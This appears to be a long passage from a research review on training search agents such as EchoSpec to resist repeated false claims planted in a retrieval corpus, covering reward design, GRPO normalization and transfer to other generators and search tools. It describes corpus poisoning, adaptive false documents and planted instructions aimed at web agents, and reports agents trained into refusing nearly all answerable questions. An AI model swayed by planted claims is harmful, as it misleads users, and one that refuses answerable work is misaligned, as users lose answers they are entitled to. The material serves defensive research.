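| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 52.6 → 20.1 | 39.2 → 30.8 | 52.2 → 69.7 |
| Trained with an exact-match reward | 72.0 → 31.2 | 27.0 → 33.7 | 56.8 → 81.9 |
| Trained with a penalty for wrong answers | 65.4 → 22.1 | 31.2 → 24.5 | 66.3 → 84.5 |

Agents that found the evidence usually sided with it, and eight copies of a false claim swayed them about as much as one. But the extra copies made agents much less likely to find the evidence. Copies push the evidence off the first page of results, and agents usually stop at that page whether the copies are true or false. Eight copies of the right answer raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, while eight copies of a wrong answer lowered it to 5–9%.

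The figures for agents that found the evidence come from few questions. With eight copies present, the untrained model retrieved the evidence for only about 40 of the roughly 200 questions that count for it, and those 40 may have been easier than the rest.

Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, replayed models' own wrong answers to them and varied how the evidence arrived. Putting the right page at the top of the search results often didn't help, because the agent never opened it. Inserting the decisive passage directly into the text the model was reading raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with inserting a neutral passage. Nemotron still ran out of searches without answering in 19 of 51 runs.

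Finding the evidence more often wouldn't fully solve the problem either. If the untrained agent had retrieved it as often with eight copies of the false claim as with one, and nothing else had changed, it would still have adopted the claim on about 49% of questions instead of 62%, based on the figures in the table.

The forced-search tests are also hard to reconcile with the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues made the untrained model search at least three times and told it to verify the linking facts. It retrieved the evidence in 27.5% of runs, slightly more than EchoSpec later did, but its conditional deference was still 54.1%. They explain that such agents waste searches on the false answer and often accept the copied claim even after they retrieve the evidence.

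In one of their transcripts, the question is who wrote a song performed by Brandi Carlile, and the copies name her bandmate Tim Hanseroth instead of Phil Hanseroth. Search-R1 then searches for "Tim Hanseroth", learns that he does write songs for Carlile, takes this as confirmation, and gives the wrong name. The extra search was wasted because it looked up the suggested answer instead of the song.

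### Six versions of one corpus

To teach a better habit, Yang and colleagues alter the corpus in five ways, so that an agent can't succeed by always trusting or always distrusting repeated claims. They know the right answer for each version.

One test question asks when the person William Flannery worked for as an architect entered the publishing business. This is a two-hop question, meaning the agent has to combine two facts. Flannery's Wikipedia article says he worked for William Randolph Hearst. It is the linking article, because it tells the agent whom to look up next. Hearst's article is the primary evidence, and it says he entered publishing in 1887. The false copies say 1890.

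| Version | What changes | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing | 1887 |
| Duplicate | Paraphrases of the passage from Hearst's article join the corpus | 1887 |
| Inject | Short pages join the corpus, stating without support that Hearst entered publishing in 1890 | 1887 |
| Consistent | The same short pages join the corpus, but with 1887 in place of 1890 | 1887 |
| Rewrite | Hearst's own article now gives 1890 | 1890 |
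| Delete | The search tool hides the passage that gives the year | Abstain |

The pages in the inject and consistent versions have the same text except for the answer. This removes most of the cues, such as length or stock phrases, that an agent might use to spot false pages if they were written separately. The agent also can't rely on the number of copies, since eight copies can support the right year or the wrong one.

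A simple classifier that looks only at word frequencies still did slightly better than chance at telling true copies from false ones, scoring 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the copies differ only in their answers, the remaining cue is probably there, perhaps because the invented answers fit slightly less well.

Even with matched text, an agent could tell the copies from the primary evidence, because the copies are bare claims and the evidence is part of an encyclopedia article. It could do well in every version by ignoring bare claims and looking for the relevant article. That rule is sensible for many searches, but it wouldn't protect an agent from a false claim in a well-written article. The rewrite version even trains the agent to repeat the claims in an altered article.

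Deleting one passage may not remove the evidence, because other passages may give the same answer. Yang and colleagues search the corpus with the question, the article title plus the answer, and the passage itself. They hide any related passage that contains the answer and repeat this for up to four rounds. If passages with the answer keep turning up, they drop the question.

The target answers reflect what the corpus supports, whether or not it is true. An agent that remembers 1887 from its original training gets no credit for that answer when the evidence is missing, and it loses reward for it when Hearst's article gives 1890.

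### Showing the agent how to search

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the agent already shows sometimes. Untrained agents rarely search past repeated false claims, so Yang and colleagues first give their agent examples to imitate.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, produces the examples. Without help, it adopts the false claim on 63% of questions when there are eight copies of the claim, so the researchers add a note to its prompt. For the Flannery question, the note would name the articles on Flannery and Hearst in order. The note also includes an instruction to search for the people and things in the question until the model confirms the answer in the primary evidence or runs out of searches.

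Three checks decide which attempts to keep:

- The model must have found the primary evidence and given the target answer. If the evidence is missing, it must have searched at least three times before abstaining.
- It can't use a name from the note until a search result has revealed it. In the Flannery example, the model can't search for Hearst until a passage has mentioned him.
- Its reasoning can't mention the note.

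The researchers then remove the note, so each example looks as if the model had found the search path on its own. They keep 3,582 examples, with an average of 2.25 searches each. Nearly half use the unchanged corpus, 940 contain false copies, and 246 end with the model declining to answer. The smaller model trains on these examples for 60 steps, roughly one pass through the set.

### Rewards and the answering threshold

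Yang and colleagues then train the agent with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, with the primary evidence retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, without the primary evidence | α = 0.25 |
| Abstains when the evidence is deleted | 1 |
| Abstains when the question has an answer | 0 |
| Any other result | −λ = −0.1 |

Suppose the agent has retrieved the evidence and its answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and −λ with probability 1 − p, so the expected reward is

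p − (1 − p)λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the agent hasn't retrieved the evidence, a right answer earns only α, so the threshold rises to λ / (α + λ) = 0.1/0.35, or about 29%.

These thresholds are so low that an agent only 10% sure after reading the evidence should still answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the same formula solved for the penalty, which must be t/(1 − t) to make a model answer only when it is more than t confident. A 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9 points, ninety times EchoSpec's. But in Yang and colleagues' runs without worked examples, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.2 lowered accuracy on the clean corpus from 24.7% to 20.9%.

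The 29% threshold also assumes that the question has an answer in the corpus. An agent that can't find the evidence doesn't know whether it has searched badly or the researchers have deleted it. Let q be the probability that the evidence is gone, and let p now be the probability of being right if it isn't. Abstaining then has an expected reward of q, and answering has an expected reward of (1 − q) × p × (α + λ) − λ. Answering is better only when

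p > (q + λ) / ((1 − q)(α + λ))

The evidence is deleted in 12.5% of the attempts in this stage. If the agent can only estimate q from that share, the threshold rises from 29% to about 73%. If q is above roughly 19%, abstaining is better however sure the agent is. So once the agent has searched without success, the reward favors abstention much more strongly than under the formula for answerable questions.

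The reward for a right answer without evidence is low because agents often answer from memory. Zhao, Ding and colleagues checked 9,000 common training questions against the usual 2018 Wikipedia corpus in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) and found that 3,321 lacked supporting documents. An agent trained with the Search-R1 recipe still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. An ordinary outcome reward gives such answers the same credit as correct answers found by searching.

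Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for finding the right passages, whatever the agent then answers:

bonus = 0.3 × (1 if the agent retrieved the primary evidence + 0.5 × the share of linking articles it retrieved)

For the Flannery question, finding only his article earns 0.15, and finding Hearst's as well earns 0.45. The bonus is the same whether the agent answers or abstains, so it doesn't change the threshold for answering.

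Rewarding specific passages is different from rewarding an agent for not repeating itself. In *GraphEcho*, Zhang (2026) trained agents that follow links between pieces of evidence. The training reduced repeated visits, but the agents also covered fewer distinct sources, and their accuracy on scientific claims fell.

### Why the usual training algorithm cancels the penalty

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt.

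Suppose six attempts at an answerable question all fail, with two abstentions and four wrong answers. This table shows the calculation with a small penalty and one ten times larger:

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.067 | −0.667 |
| Abstention, minus the average | +0.067 | +0.667 |
| Wrong answer, minus the average | −0.033 | −0.333 |
| Standard deviation | 0.047 | 0.471 |
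| Abstention, after dividing | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Wrong answer, after dividing | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The last two rows are identical because a larger penalty increases the differences between the rewards and the standard deviation by the same factor, so λ cancels. In general, if k of G attempts abstain and the rest are wrong, the advantage of abstaining is √((G − k)/k) for any positive λ.

Division also increases the advantage of abstaining relative to that of answering correctly. In a group with one right answer and five wrong ones, the right answer's advantage is 0.92 before dividing and 2.24 after. This is about 14 times the advantage of abstaining in the group above before dividing, but only 1.6 times after. When Yang and colleagues kept the division and set λ to 0.1, the agent was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps, so they only subtract the average.

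The same problem probably explains a failure in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which gave an agent a reward of 1 for a right answer and a fixed 0.05 for refusing to answer. Without any reward for refusing, the agent answered 49% of questions correctly, so answering should have earned more than refusing. With the reward, it learned to refuse 99.9% of them. The training used GRPO with rewards normalized within each group, which would have magnified the 0.05 reward in every group where no attempt succeeded.

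*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had already proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation for a different reason, as part of removing a bias in GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the key difference between three popular algorithms. Dropping the division can cause trouble when the reward has several parts, though. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5B model called tools in the correct format 76% of the time when trained with ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time when trained without the division. EchoSpec's reward also has several parts, but its agent has already seen thousands of correctly formatted examples, which may be why it avoids this failure.

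### What the agent practices on

The reinforcement learning stage lasts 200 steps. At each step, the agent makes 12 attempts at each of 12 questions, half on the unchanged corpus and half on an altered one. False copies appear in 40% of the altered corpora, deleted evidence in 25%, true copies in 15%, and duplicated and rewritten evidence in 10% each. When the researchers add false copies, they add up to eight, and eight is the most common number.

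The search tool also hides passages the agent has already seen, so the copies on the first page of results can't also fill the second. Training takes about two hours on four large graphics processors, with a fifth running the search tool, which is little compute for this kind of research.

### Fewer false answers, but few right ones

Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 1,114 questions held out from training. Conditional deference again counts only the questions an agent answered correctly on the clean corpus. Evidence reach counts all 1,114, so it is lower here than in the diagnosis, which left out questions the agent couldn't answer.

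| Agent | Deference, one copy | Deference, three copies | Deference, eight copies | Evidence reach, eight copies | Accuracy, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 | 57.2 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Seven released agents | 33.3–53.0 | 54.2–69.6 | 58.6–72.9 | 7.3–21.0 | 3.8–12.5 |
| Exact-match reward, same questions | 35.2 | 59.5 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| EchoSpec, average of three runs | 14.3 | 23.9 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 |

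The drop in deference is too large to be chance, since EchoSpec's result with eight copies varied by only about 4.5 points between training runs. The method also worked on other models. With eight copies, deference fell from 62.5% to 30.4% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 70.0% to 30.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, though each result comes from a single run. Deference also stayed well below that of the released agents when an unfamiliar model wrote the false claims and when the agent used search tools it hadn't trained on.

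On the Flannery question, Search-R1 searched once, received three copies of the false claim, and answered 1890. The EchoSpec agent's first search returned some copies as well as Flannery's article. It then searched for Hearst's biography and for his start in publishing, found the article, and answered 1887. Over the whole test, with eight copies of the false claim present, the EchoSpec agent made about 2.8 searches per question, compared with about 1.9 for Search-R1.

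But the EchoSpec agent still fails to find the evidence about three times out of four. These questions are hard for small models even without false claims. EchoSpec answered 27.3% of them correctly on the clean corpus and 16.7% with eight copies, so it kept about 61% of its accuracy. Search-R1 had nearly the same score on the clean corpus, 26.3%, but kept about 26% of its accuracy.

Gaps in the corpus may lower scores in this kind of test. Zhao and colleagues found that the corpus lacked 295,331 supporting documents for three popular question sets, and that adding them raised scores by two to six points. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by using only questions with an identified passage that states the answer.

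An agent can have low deference without finding the truth, because it can abstain or give a different wrong answer. With eight copies of the false claim, TrustRAG, an existing defense that groups similar search results and removes suspicious ones, reduced the untrained model's deference to 22.8%, lower than EchoSpec's. But the model's accuracy was only 9.4%, because removing the copies doesn't retrieve the evidence they displaced. On the Flannery question, the filter removed the false copies, but none of the remaining passages covered Hearst's start in publishing, so the model abstained.

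Combining EchoSpec with TrustRAG worked well, giving a deference of 12.8% and an accuracy of 19.0%. Returning five passages per search instead of three raised accuracy about as much, to 20.2%, while doubling the search limit raised it only to 18.3%.

### Which parts of the training matter

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the results with eight false copies:

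| Training | Deference | Evidence reach | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.9 | 25.8 | 3 |
| Worked examples only | 47.2 | 21.0 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 69.4 | 9.4 | 1 |
| Full method, examples written by the 7B model | 51.5 | 23.5 | 2 |
| Full method, no penalty for wrong answers (λ = 0) | 29.3 | 28.7 | 1 |
| Full method, full reward without evidence (α = 1) | 31.1 | 26.5 | 1 |
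| Full method, no bonus for finding evidence | 29.1 | 26.2 | 1 |

Training on worked examples alone reduced the model's deference to repeated false claims from 58.8% to 47.2%, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 28.9%. Reinforcement learning without the examples raised deference above the untrained model's level.

The details of the reward hardly affected deference. The right comparison for the variants in the last three rows is 32.4%, the full method's result from the same random starting point, and all three did at least as well. The penalty affects how often the agent abstains, but it isn't what stops the agent from believing the copies.

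The quality of the examples mattered much more. When the 7B model wrote its own examples, with the same kind of note in its prompt, deference was 51.5% even after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues kept fewer of its attempts (2,537 against 3,582), and the mix of corpora was different, so some of the gap may come from the amount and type of practice. Still, the strongest result depends on learning from a larger model, which a developer training the largest available model wouldn't have.

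Finding the evidence more often can't account for all of EchoSpec's success. The agent that learned from the 7B model's examples reached the evidence in 23.5% of runs, almost as often as the full method, but its deference was over 20 points higher. EchoSpec also made its agent less likely to adopt the false claim, whether or not the agent had found the evidence. When the agent retrieved the evidence, it adopted the claim on 6% to 13% of questions, depending on which model had written the copies, compared with 31% for the untrained model. When it missed the evidence, it adopted the claim on 32% to 57%, compared with 70%.

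When all six attempts at a question adopt the false claim, comparing them teaches the agent nothing. An optional setting therefore also compares them with attempts on the unchanged corpus, where the agent may have succeeded. This didn't help overall. Deference was slightly lower with one copy (12.8%) but slightly higher with eight (31.5%).

### Is practice with false claims enough?

Training by exposure means showing an agent bad documents, rewarding good answers, and expecting the agent to work out the rest. The failure of reinforcement learning alone is evidence against this approach only if the agent that failed had practiced on the false copies.

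Yang and colleagues don't say outright that this run trained on altered corpora. They describe it as their method without the worked examples, which implies the usual mix of altered corpora, including false copies in 40% of them. Another result supports this reading. In a series of runs without worked examples, the agent still abstained on 31.3% of deleted-evidence questions when the penalty was zero. With no penalty and no deleted evidence in training, abstaining would never have earned a reward, and agents trained with an exact-match reward on ordinary questions almost stopped abstaining. So the agents in those runs very likely trained on altered corpora.

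If the run without examples used the standard settings, the agent made about 5,800 attempts with false copies in the corpus. Its deference rose from 58.8% before training to 69.4% after.

Practice could be wasted when no attempt in a group gives a right answer to reinforce. With eight copies, the untrained model answers 5.5% of questions correctly. If every attempt had that chance of success, only about 29% of groups of six attempts would contain a right answer. After the worked examples, accuracy is 13.9%, and the share rises to about 59%. The real shares are probably lower in both cases, because successes tend to cluster on the same easy questions.

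Zhang, Fan and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the starting point when they tried to teach agents to refuse. They made 30% of the training questions unanswerable and trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The version that went straight into reinforcement learning refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell to 30.5%, from 47.2% without the unanswerable questions. The other version, which had first learned from 5,000 worked examples that contained no refusals, refused only 1.8%, probably because it had stopped refusing before reinforcement learning began.

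ZeroSearch also relies on exposure, but reinforcement learning can build on the fact that untrained agents already sometimes search again after a useless page. They search past a page that contains an answer much less often, so adding false documents to ZeroSearch's simulator might not be enough to teach this. Yu and colleagues propose a training world full of false articles, which could run into the same problem unless its agents start with some ability to check claims.

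The case against exposure alone is still weak because it rests on one training run of a 7B model. A stronger model might find the evidence often enough to learn without worked examples. Yang and colleagues also didn't test an agent that learns from the worked examples and then practices only on the unchanged corpus, so we can't tell how much of the 18-point gain from reinforcement learning came from the false copies and how much from more practice at searching.

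## Does the skill carry over to bad documents written by a different generator?

Part of the skill carries over. Yang and colleagues trained EchoSpec's 7B agent on false claims written by Qwen3-32B, then tested it on claims written by Microsoft's open model Phi-4. With eight copies of a claim in the corpus, the agent kept a little over half of its improvement. It still followed the primary evidence when it found that evidence. When it didn't find it, it accepted the claim in Phi-4's copies almost twice as often as in Qwen's. No experiment found so far has trained agents against false claims and then tested them on real misleading web pages.

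### How an agent comes to learn the style

Suppose one model, working from one prompt, writes every false page in the training set and often opens them with "Steeped in maritime history". In some attempts at the Kessing Point question, the agent skips the page with that opening and takes the date from another result. In others, it searches for the harbor board's report. Both approaches give 1887 and earn a reward of 1, so GRPO favors neither. If the extra search fails one time in five, the attempts that use it earn an average reward of 0.8, and training favors the attempts that relied on the phrase.

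An agent that learned to spot false pages by their generator's style will fail when a local historian writes one, because it has had no practice at checking the date. In ZeroSearch, agents did better on Google when their simulator had learned to imitate a real search engine's style, which was an early hint of this problem.

Research on misinformation detectors, which label a text as true or false, shows how strongly training can reward a shortcut cue. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, had a language model rewrite articles to change their tone, sentiment or vocabulary while keeping their claims. They then reversed the link between the cue and the truth. For example, if most of the false articles in training sounded negative, most of the false articles in the test sounded positive. These are the average accuracies over 16 datasets:

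| Detector | Ordinary test | Sentiment reversed | Tone reversed | Word choice reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained | 78.1 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| DeBERTa, trained | 80.2 | 19.2 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Mistral, prompted only | 53.9 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3, prompted only | 58.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 |

A detector that guessed at random would do far better than 7%. The trained detectors had learned the cue so well that they applied it to nearly every article and got nearly every one wrong. The accuracy of the two prompted models, which had no training on these datasets, barely changed, but it was already low.

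Reversing a cue is harsher than most real changes, which would probably just remove it. But cues also occur in datasets where nobody planted them. When Wan and colleagues split an existing collection of rumors by sentiment, DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 89.7% on a random split to 31.0% on one that reversed the sentiment cue. On some other collections it didn't fall at all, so the drop depends on which cues a dataset contains.

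A writer can also change the style of a false story without changing its content. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) asked ten people to judge news items. They spotted 40.7% of the false stories that humans had written, but only 24.2% of those that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound serious, calm and convincing. Simple paraphrasing made little difference (38.4%). An agent that had learned to distrust sloppy writing would struggle with the rewritten stories.

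### How to test for a shortcut

One test that takes little compute is to train a simple classifier on word frequencies and see whether it can separate the true documents from the false ones. If it can, an agent could learn to do the same. On EchoSpec's test sets, such a classifier was only slightly better than chance at telling true copies from false ones.

That result covers only one comparison, though. Yang and colleagues don't report how well the classifier separates the copies from the Wikipedia passages that contain the evidence. It would probably do well, because the copies are short, unsupported claims and the passages are excerpts from longer articles. A word-frequency classifier can also miss cues that a language model would detect, such as sentence rhythm or an oddly vague detail.

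Paired texts, such as EchoSpec's true and false copies, are a stronger safeguard because only the answer differs between them. If a phrase the generator overuses appears equally often with 1878 and 1887, the agent can't use it to tell which date is right. The agent can still use it to recognize planted pages, which helps if the evidence is always on other pages.

Another option is to test with a second generator, as Yang and colleagues did. Cues peculiar to the first generator should then stop working. However, language models write alike in many ways, so this test can be easy to pass. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took detectors trained to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones and tested them on text from five other models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a detector built on the RoBERTa model scored between 0.976 and 0.993. Scores dropped much more when the kind of question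 changed, and a DeBERTa detector fell to between 0.499 and 0.607.

Results are similar in fake-news detection. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) presents a detector that looks for traces of machine writing. On fake news from three other models, it beat the next-best method by 2.0 to 4.0 points of accuracy.

An agent trained on bad documents from one generator could pass a test on documents from another by distrusting machine-written text in general. It would doubt accurate pages written by a machine and believe false pages written by a person. A better test would also change the subject matter and the format, and include false pages by human authors.

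### EchoSpec on Phi-4's claims

Yang and colleagues built one test set of 507 questions with Qwen3-32B's claims and another of 607 questions with Phi-4's. Neither set shares questions with the training data. These are the percentages with eight copies of the false claim in the corpus:

| | Qwen3-32B's claims | Phi-4's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional deference, untrained model | 57.1 | 60.5 |
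| Conditional deference, EchoSpec agent | 19.0 | 38.8 |
| Evidence reach, EchoSpec agent | 27.7 | 24.0 |
| EchoSpec deference when it found the evidence | 5.6 | 13.0 |
| EchoSpec deference when it missed the evidence | 31.9 | 57.0 |
| EchoSpec abstention when it missed the evidence | 30.6 | 15.2 |

Training lowered deference by 38.1 points on Qwen's claims and by 21.7 points on Phi-4's, so about 57% of the gain carried over. With a single copy of the claim, the share was higher, with reductions of 29.0 and 26.2 points. With three copies, only about half carried over. The Llama version of the agent showed a similar gap, with deference of 23.6% on Qwen's claims and 37.7% on Phi-4's.

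Separating the cases where the agent found the evidence from those where it missed it helps explain the loss. When the agent found the evidence, it mostly believed it, whichever model had written the copies.

The change was larger when the agent missed the evidence. With false claims written by Qwen, it often abstained instead of repeating the copied claim. With those written by Phi-4, it abstained half as often and adopted the false claim on most questions.

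Yang and colleagues attribute nearly the entire gap between the two generators to cases where the agent missed the evidence, but their averages suggest a slightly smaller share. To produce the overall figures, the agent must have found the evidence on roughly 49% of the relevant questions in the Qwen set and 41% in the Phi-4 set. On that estimate, the higher deference after missing the evidence accounts for about 13 of the 20 points. Finding the evidence less often and resisting the claim less well after finding it account for three or four points each.

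The agent abstained less with Phi-4's copies, probably because it had partly learned to treat Qwen's phrasing as a sign that a claim had no support. When the researchers deleted the evidence and planted no claims, it abstained about equally often on both question sets (37.5% and 37.6%), so it was no less willing to abstain on the Phi-4 questions in general.

### Could the questions explain the gap?

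The two test sets differ in their questions as well as their generators, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the generator. The gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Each run of the agent answered about 130 questions correctly on the clean corpus in the Qwen set and about 175 in the Phi-4 set. With samples of that size, a ten-point gap could easily be chance, but a 20-point gap probably isn't.

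Phi-4's claims also weren't more persuasive in general. Search-R1 deferred on 70.5% of questions with Qwen's claims and 67.6% with Phi-4's. R1-Searcher, another released agent, deferred on 64.8% and 59.1%. The version of EchoSpec without worked examples also did no worse with Phi-4's claims (71.0% and 67.9%), but it hadn't learned to resist the copies. Only the agents that had learned to resist them did much worse with Phi-4's claims.

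Some doubt remains because Phi-4 chose the wrong answers as well as writing the claims for them. In the question about the Brandi Carlile song, it replaced the songwriter with his twin, who plays in the same band. If Phi-4's wrong answers were harder to rule out by careful searching, a careful agent would be hurt more than one that stopped at the first page. Having both models write claims for the same questions and the same wrong answers would settle this.

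### Changing the search tool

EchoSpec's agent trained with one search tool, e5, which converts queries and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Without retraining the agent, Yang and colleagues then replaced e5 with either BGE, which works in the same general way, or BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query.

| Search tool | Untrained deference | EchoSpec deference | EchoSpec evidence reach | EchoSpec accuracy |
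|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5 (used in training) | 58.8 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| BGE | 61.7 | 29.4 | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| BM25 | 60.6 | 25.1 | 22.5 | 14.4 |

These figures combine both question sets and again use eight false copies. Almost all of the resistance carried over, even to BM25, which can return quite different passages for the same query. The TrustRAG filter's results depended more on the search tool. With the filter, the untrained model's deference was 22.8% using e5 and 33.4% using BM25.

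The agent has evidently learned something that doesn't rely on one tool's rankings. But the corpus contained the same Wikipedia passages and generated claims each time, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar documents.

### What did the agent learn?

An agent that weighs credibility would check who is making a claim, how they could know, and whether anyone independent confirms it. EchoSpec's agent has little information for most of these checks because its search tool doesn't label the source of a passage. It could instead have learned a simpler rule: ignore bare claims and look for the relevant encyclopedia article.

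The EchoSpec agent's reaction to true copies fits the simpler rule of discounting bare claims whether or not they are true, which is sensible when true and false ones look the same. Eight copies of the right answer in Qwen's wording raised the untrained model's accuracy by 35 points, from 16.6% to 51.7%, but raised the EchoSpec agent's by only 18, from 25.9% to 44.2%. The difference was smaller with Phi-4's wording, where the untrained model gained about 24 points and the EchoSpec agent 15.

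The rewrite corpora directly reward trusting the main article, because the target answer in them is whatever the altered article states. On the two test sets, the trained agent gave the altered answer to 13.5% and 16.9% of questions, compared with 7.9% and 10.2% for the untrained model. Trusting the main article is often reasonable, since an agent that never updated its beliefs would be useless for search.

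The agent also learned a useful way of searching, which it used on questions with no planted documents. One such question asks which company the financier who owned Indian Mound Cottage helped found. Search-R1 searched once, found an irrelevant passage about real-estate financiers, and answered "American Realty Capital". The EchoSpec agent kept rewording its query until it found the article on the cottage, which named William Rockefeller as the owner, then looked him up and answered "Standard Oil". This is a selected example, but looking up the people and things named in a question should help with false claims from any generator.

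Researchers could tell the two rules apart by putting the truth in an unpolished document and the falsehood in an encyclopedia-style one. For the lighthouse, the harbor board's report might be a badly scanned table, and the false 1878 date might appear in a fluent article. An agent that looks for a familiar form would pick the article, while one that weighs credibility would have a reason to prefer the table, provided it could see where each document came from.

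### From synthetic falsehoods to real ones

Research on classifiers gives mixed evidence on whether machine-written falsehoods prepare a model for real ones. *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a tweet supports or opposes a false claim. With 5,000 real examples, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.773. Adding four times as many posts written by GPT-4o raised the score to 0.793, while posts written by GPT-3.5 lowered it to 0.692. Translating the real tweets into another language and back, a much cheaper method, gave 0.789.

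One problem was that the generators didn't always do as asked. GPT-3.5 refused 18.7% of the requests. When the researchers asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet claiming that garlic soup cures COVID-19, one of the four tweets said that it doesn't. Training an agent with that tweet labeled false would teach it to reject a true document.

Poliakov and Shvai (2025) got much better results in *MisSynth*. They had a language model write misleading arguments based on passages from the scientific papers that real misinformation had distorted. Training on these arguments raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score for naming the fallacies in real scientific misinformation by more than 35 points. They warn that formulaic synthetic examples could produce a model that catches only AI-made misinformation. Their task is also easier in one respect, because the model is told that the argument is flawed and only has to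 name the fallacy.

The closest test to what a search agent needs comes from Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*. They trained two small models on 249 generated false notices, such as bogus payment requests, which the models should refuse to act on. The training set also had 249 genuine notices. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, about half of them scam text messages and the rest false claims from fact-checking archives. These are the percentages of attacks on which each model took the harmful action:

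| Model and procedure | Untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rates credibility first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rates credibility first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 |

The skill that models learned from generated falsehoods carried over to material the generator hadn't written. Training only on genuine notices made the models more likely to accept false claims, much as ordinary training on clean text seems to do with search agents.

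But much of the protection depended on asking the model to rate the notice's credibility before it acted. Without that question, the result for Llama varied so much among three training runs that the benefit could be zero. A search agent doesn't normally stop to rate each page, so it might have the skill and not use it. The attacks also arrived as messages with a request attached, so the models didn't have to find the false information by searching, and they didn't have to look for a better source. The models also used the same tools in training and testing.

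*Don't Click That* (2026) trains web agents to resist deceptive interfaces, but it deals with where to click rather than which claims to believe. SealQA, which *Web$hell* (2026) uses to evaluate agents, may be a suitable test for false claims because its questions return conflicting, misleading or incomplete search results. Its hard version has 254 questions. Running EchoSpec's agent and the untrained model on them would show whether the resistance carries over beyond Wikipedia. For a fair comparison, the search results would have to be saved so that both agents saw the same pages.

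### When the false documents adapt

Even a good result on real pages might not last, because people who write misleading pages can change them. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested search agents against false documents that changed in response to the agents' defenses. It counted an attack as successful if the agent relied on the false document or could no longer settle on an answer.

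The adapting documents succeeded in 60.5% to 64.9% of cases, averaged over five models and three question sets, even after the researchers updated the defenses. Two methods that didn't adapt succeeded in 18.1% and 37.5%. Often the agent gave up without believing the false document. On HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 88% of questions correctly without an attack. In the last round, it relied on the false document for 11% of the questions and failed to reach an answer for 75%.

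Filters that look for suspicious keywords or unusual wording barely helped, as you would expect if surface cues are easy to remove. The best defense was to describe the current attacks in the agent's prompt. None of the defenses involved training the model, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent like EchoSpec's would perform. But EchoSpec's agent was less resistant to a generator that wasn't designed to fool it, which suggests it might also do poorly against these attacks.

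Letting the generator adapt during training too may help, because the model then can't rely on one fixed style. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a fake-news detector this way and tested it on fake articles from GPT-5.3 Instant, which was not used in training. The detector scored about 69 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Detectors trained against a fixed generator scored between 63 and 67.

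Access to evidence mattered more than the adapting generator. When the detector couldn't look up related news stories, its score fell to about 61. Other reports give a detector something to check an article against when the article's style is unfamiliar. Similarly, EchoSpec's agent resisted Phi-4's claims much better once it had found the evidence.

*AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains a 4B web agent on simulated pages while an adversary learns to plant instructions that distract it from its task. When tested with a stronger adversary that it hadn't trained against, the agent completed 33.6% more tasks than the untrained version. Its general improvement at web tasks also carried over to a real browser. Resisting planted instructions is a different skill from doubting false claims, because an agent can ignore any instruction that doesn't come from its user but can't ignore every claim it reads.

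## Does the agent become more discerning, or only more doubtful?

EchoSpec's agents tend to decline the questions that other agents get wrong, so their doubt is somewhat selective. But they also miss many correct answers when a repeated claim is true, and the 7B Qwen agent is barely better than the untrained model at noticing that evidence is missing.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells bad cases from good ones, from bias, which is how readily they call a case bad. A single error rate mixes the two. A discerning agent has high sensitivity, while an agent with blanket distrust has a strong bias toward doubt.

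Suppose three agents read the same true and false pages about the Kessing Point lighthouse:

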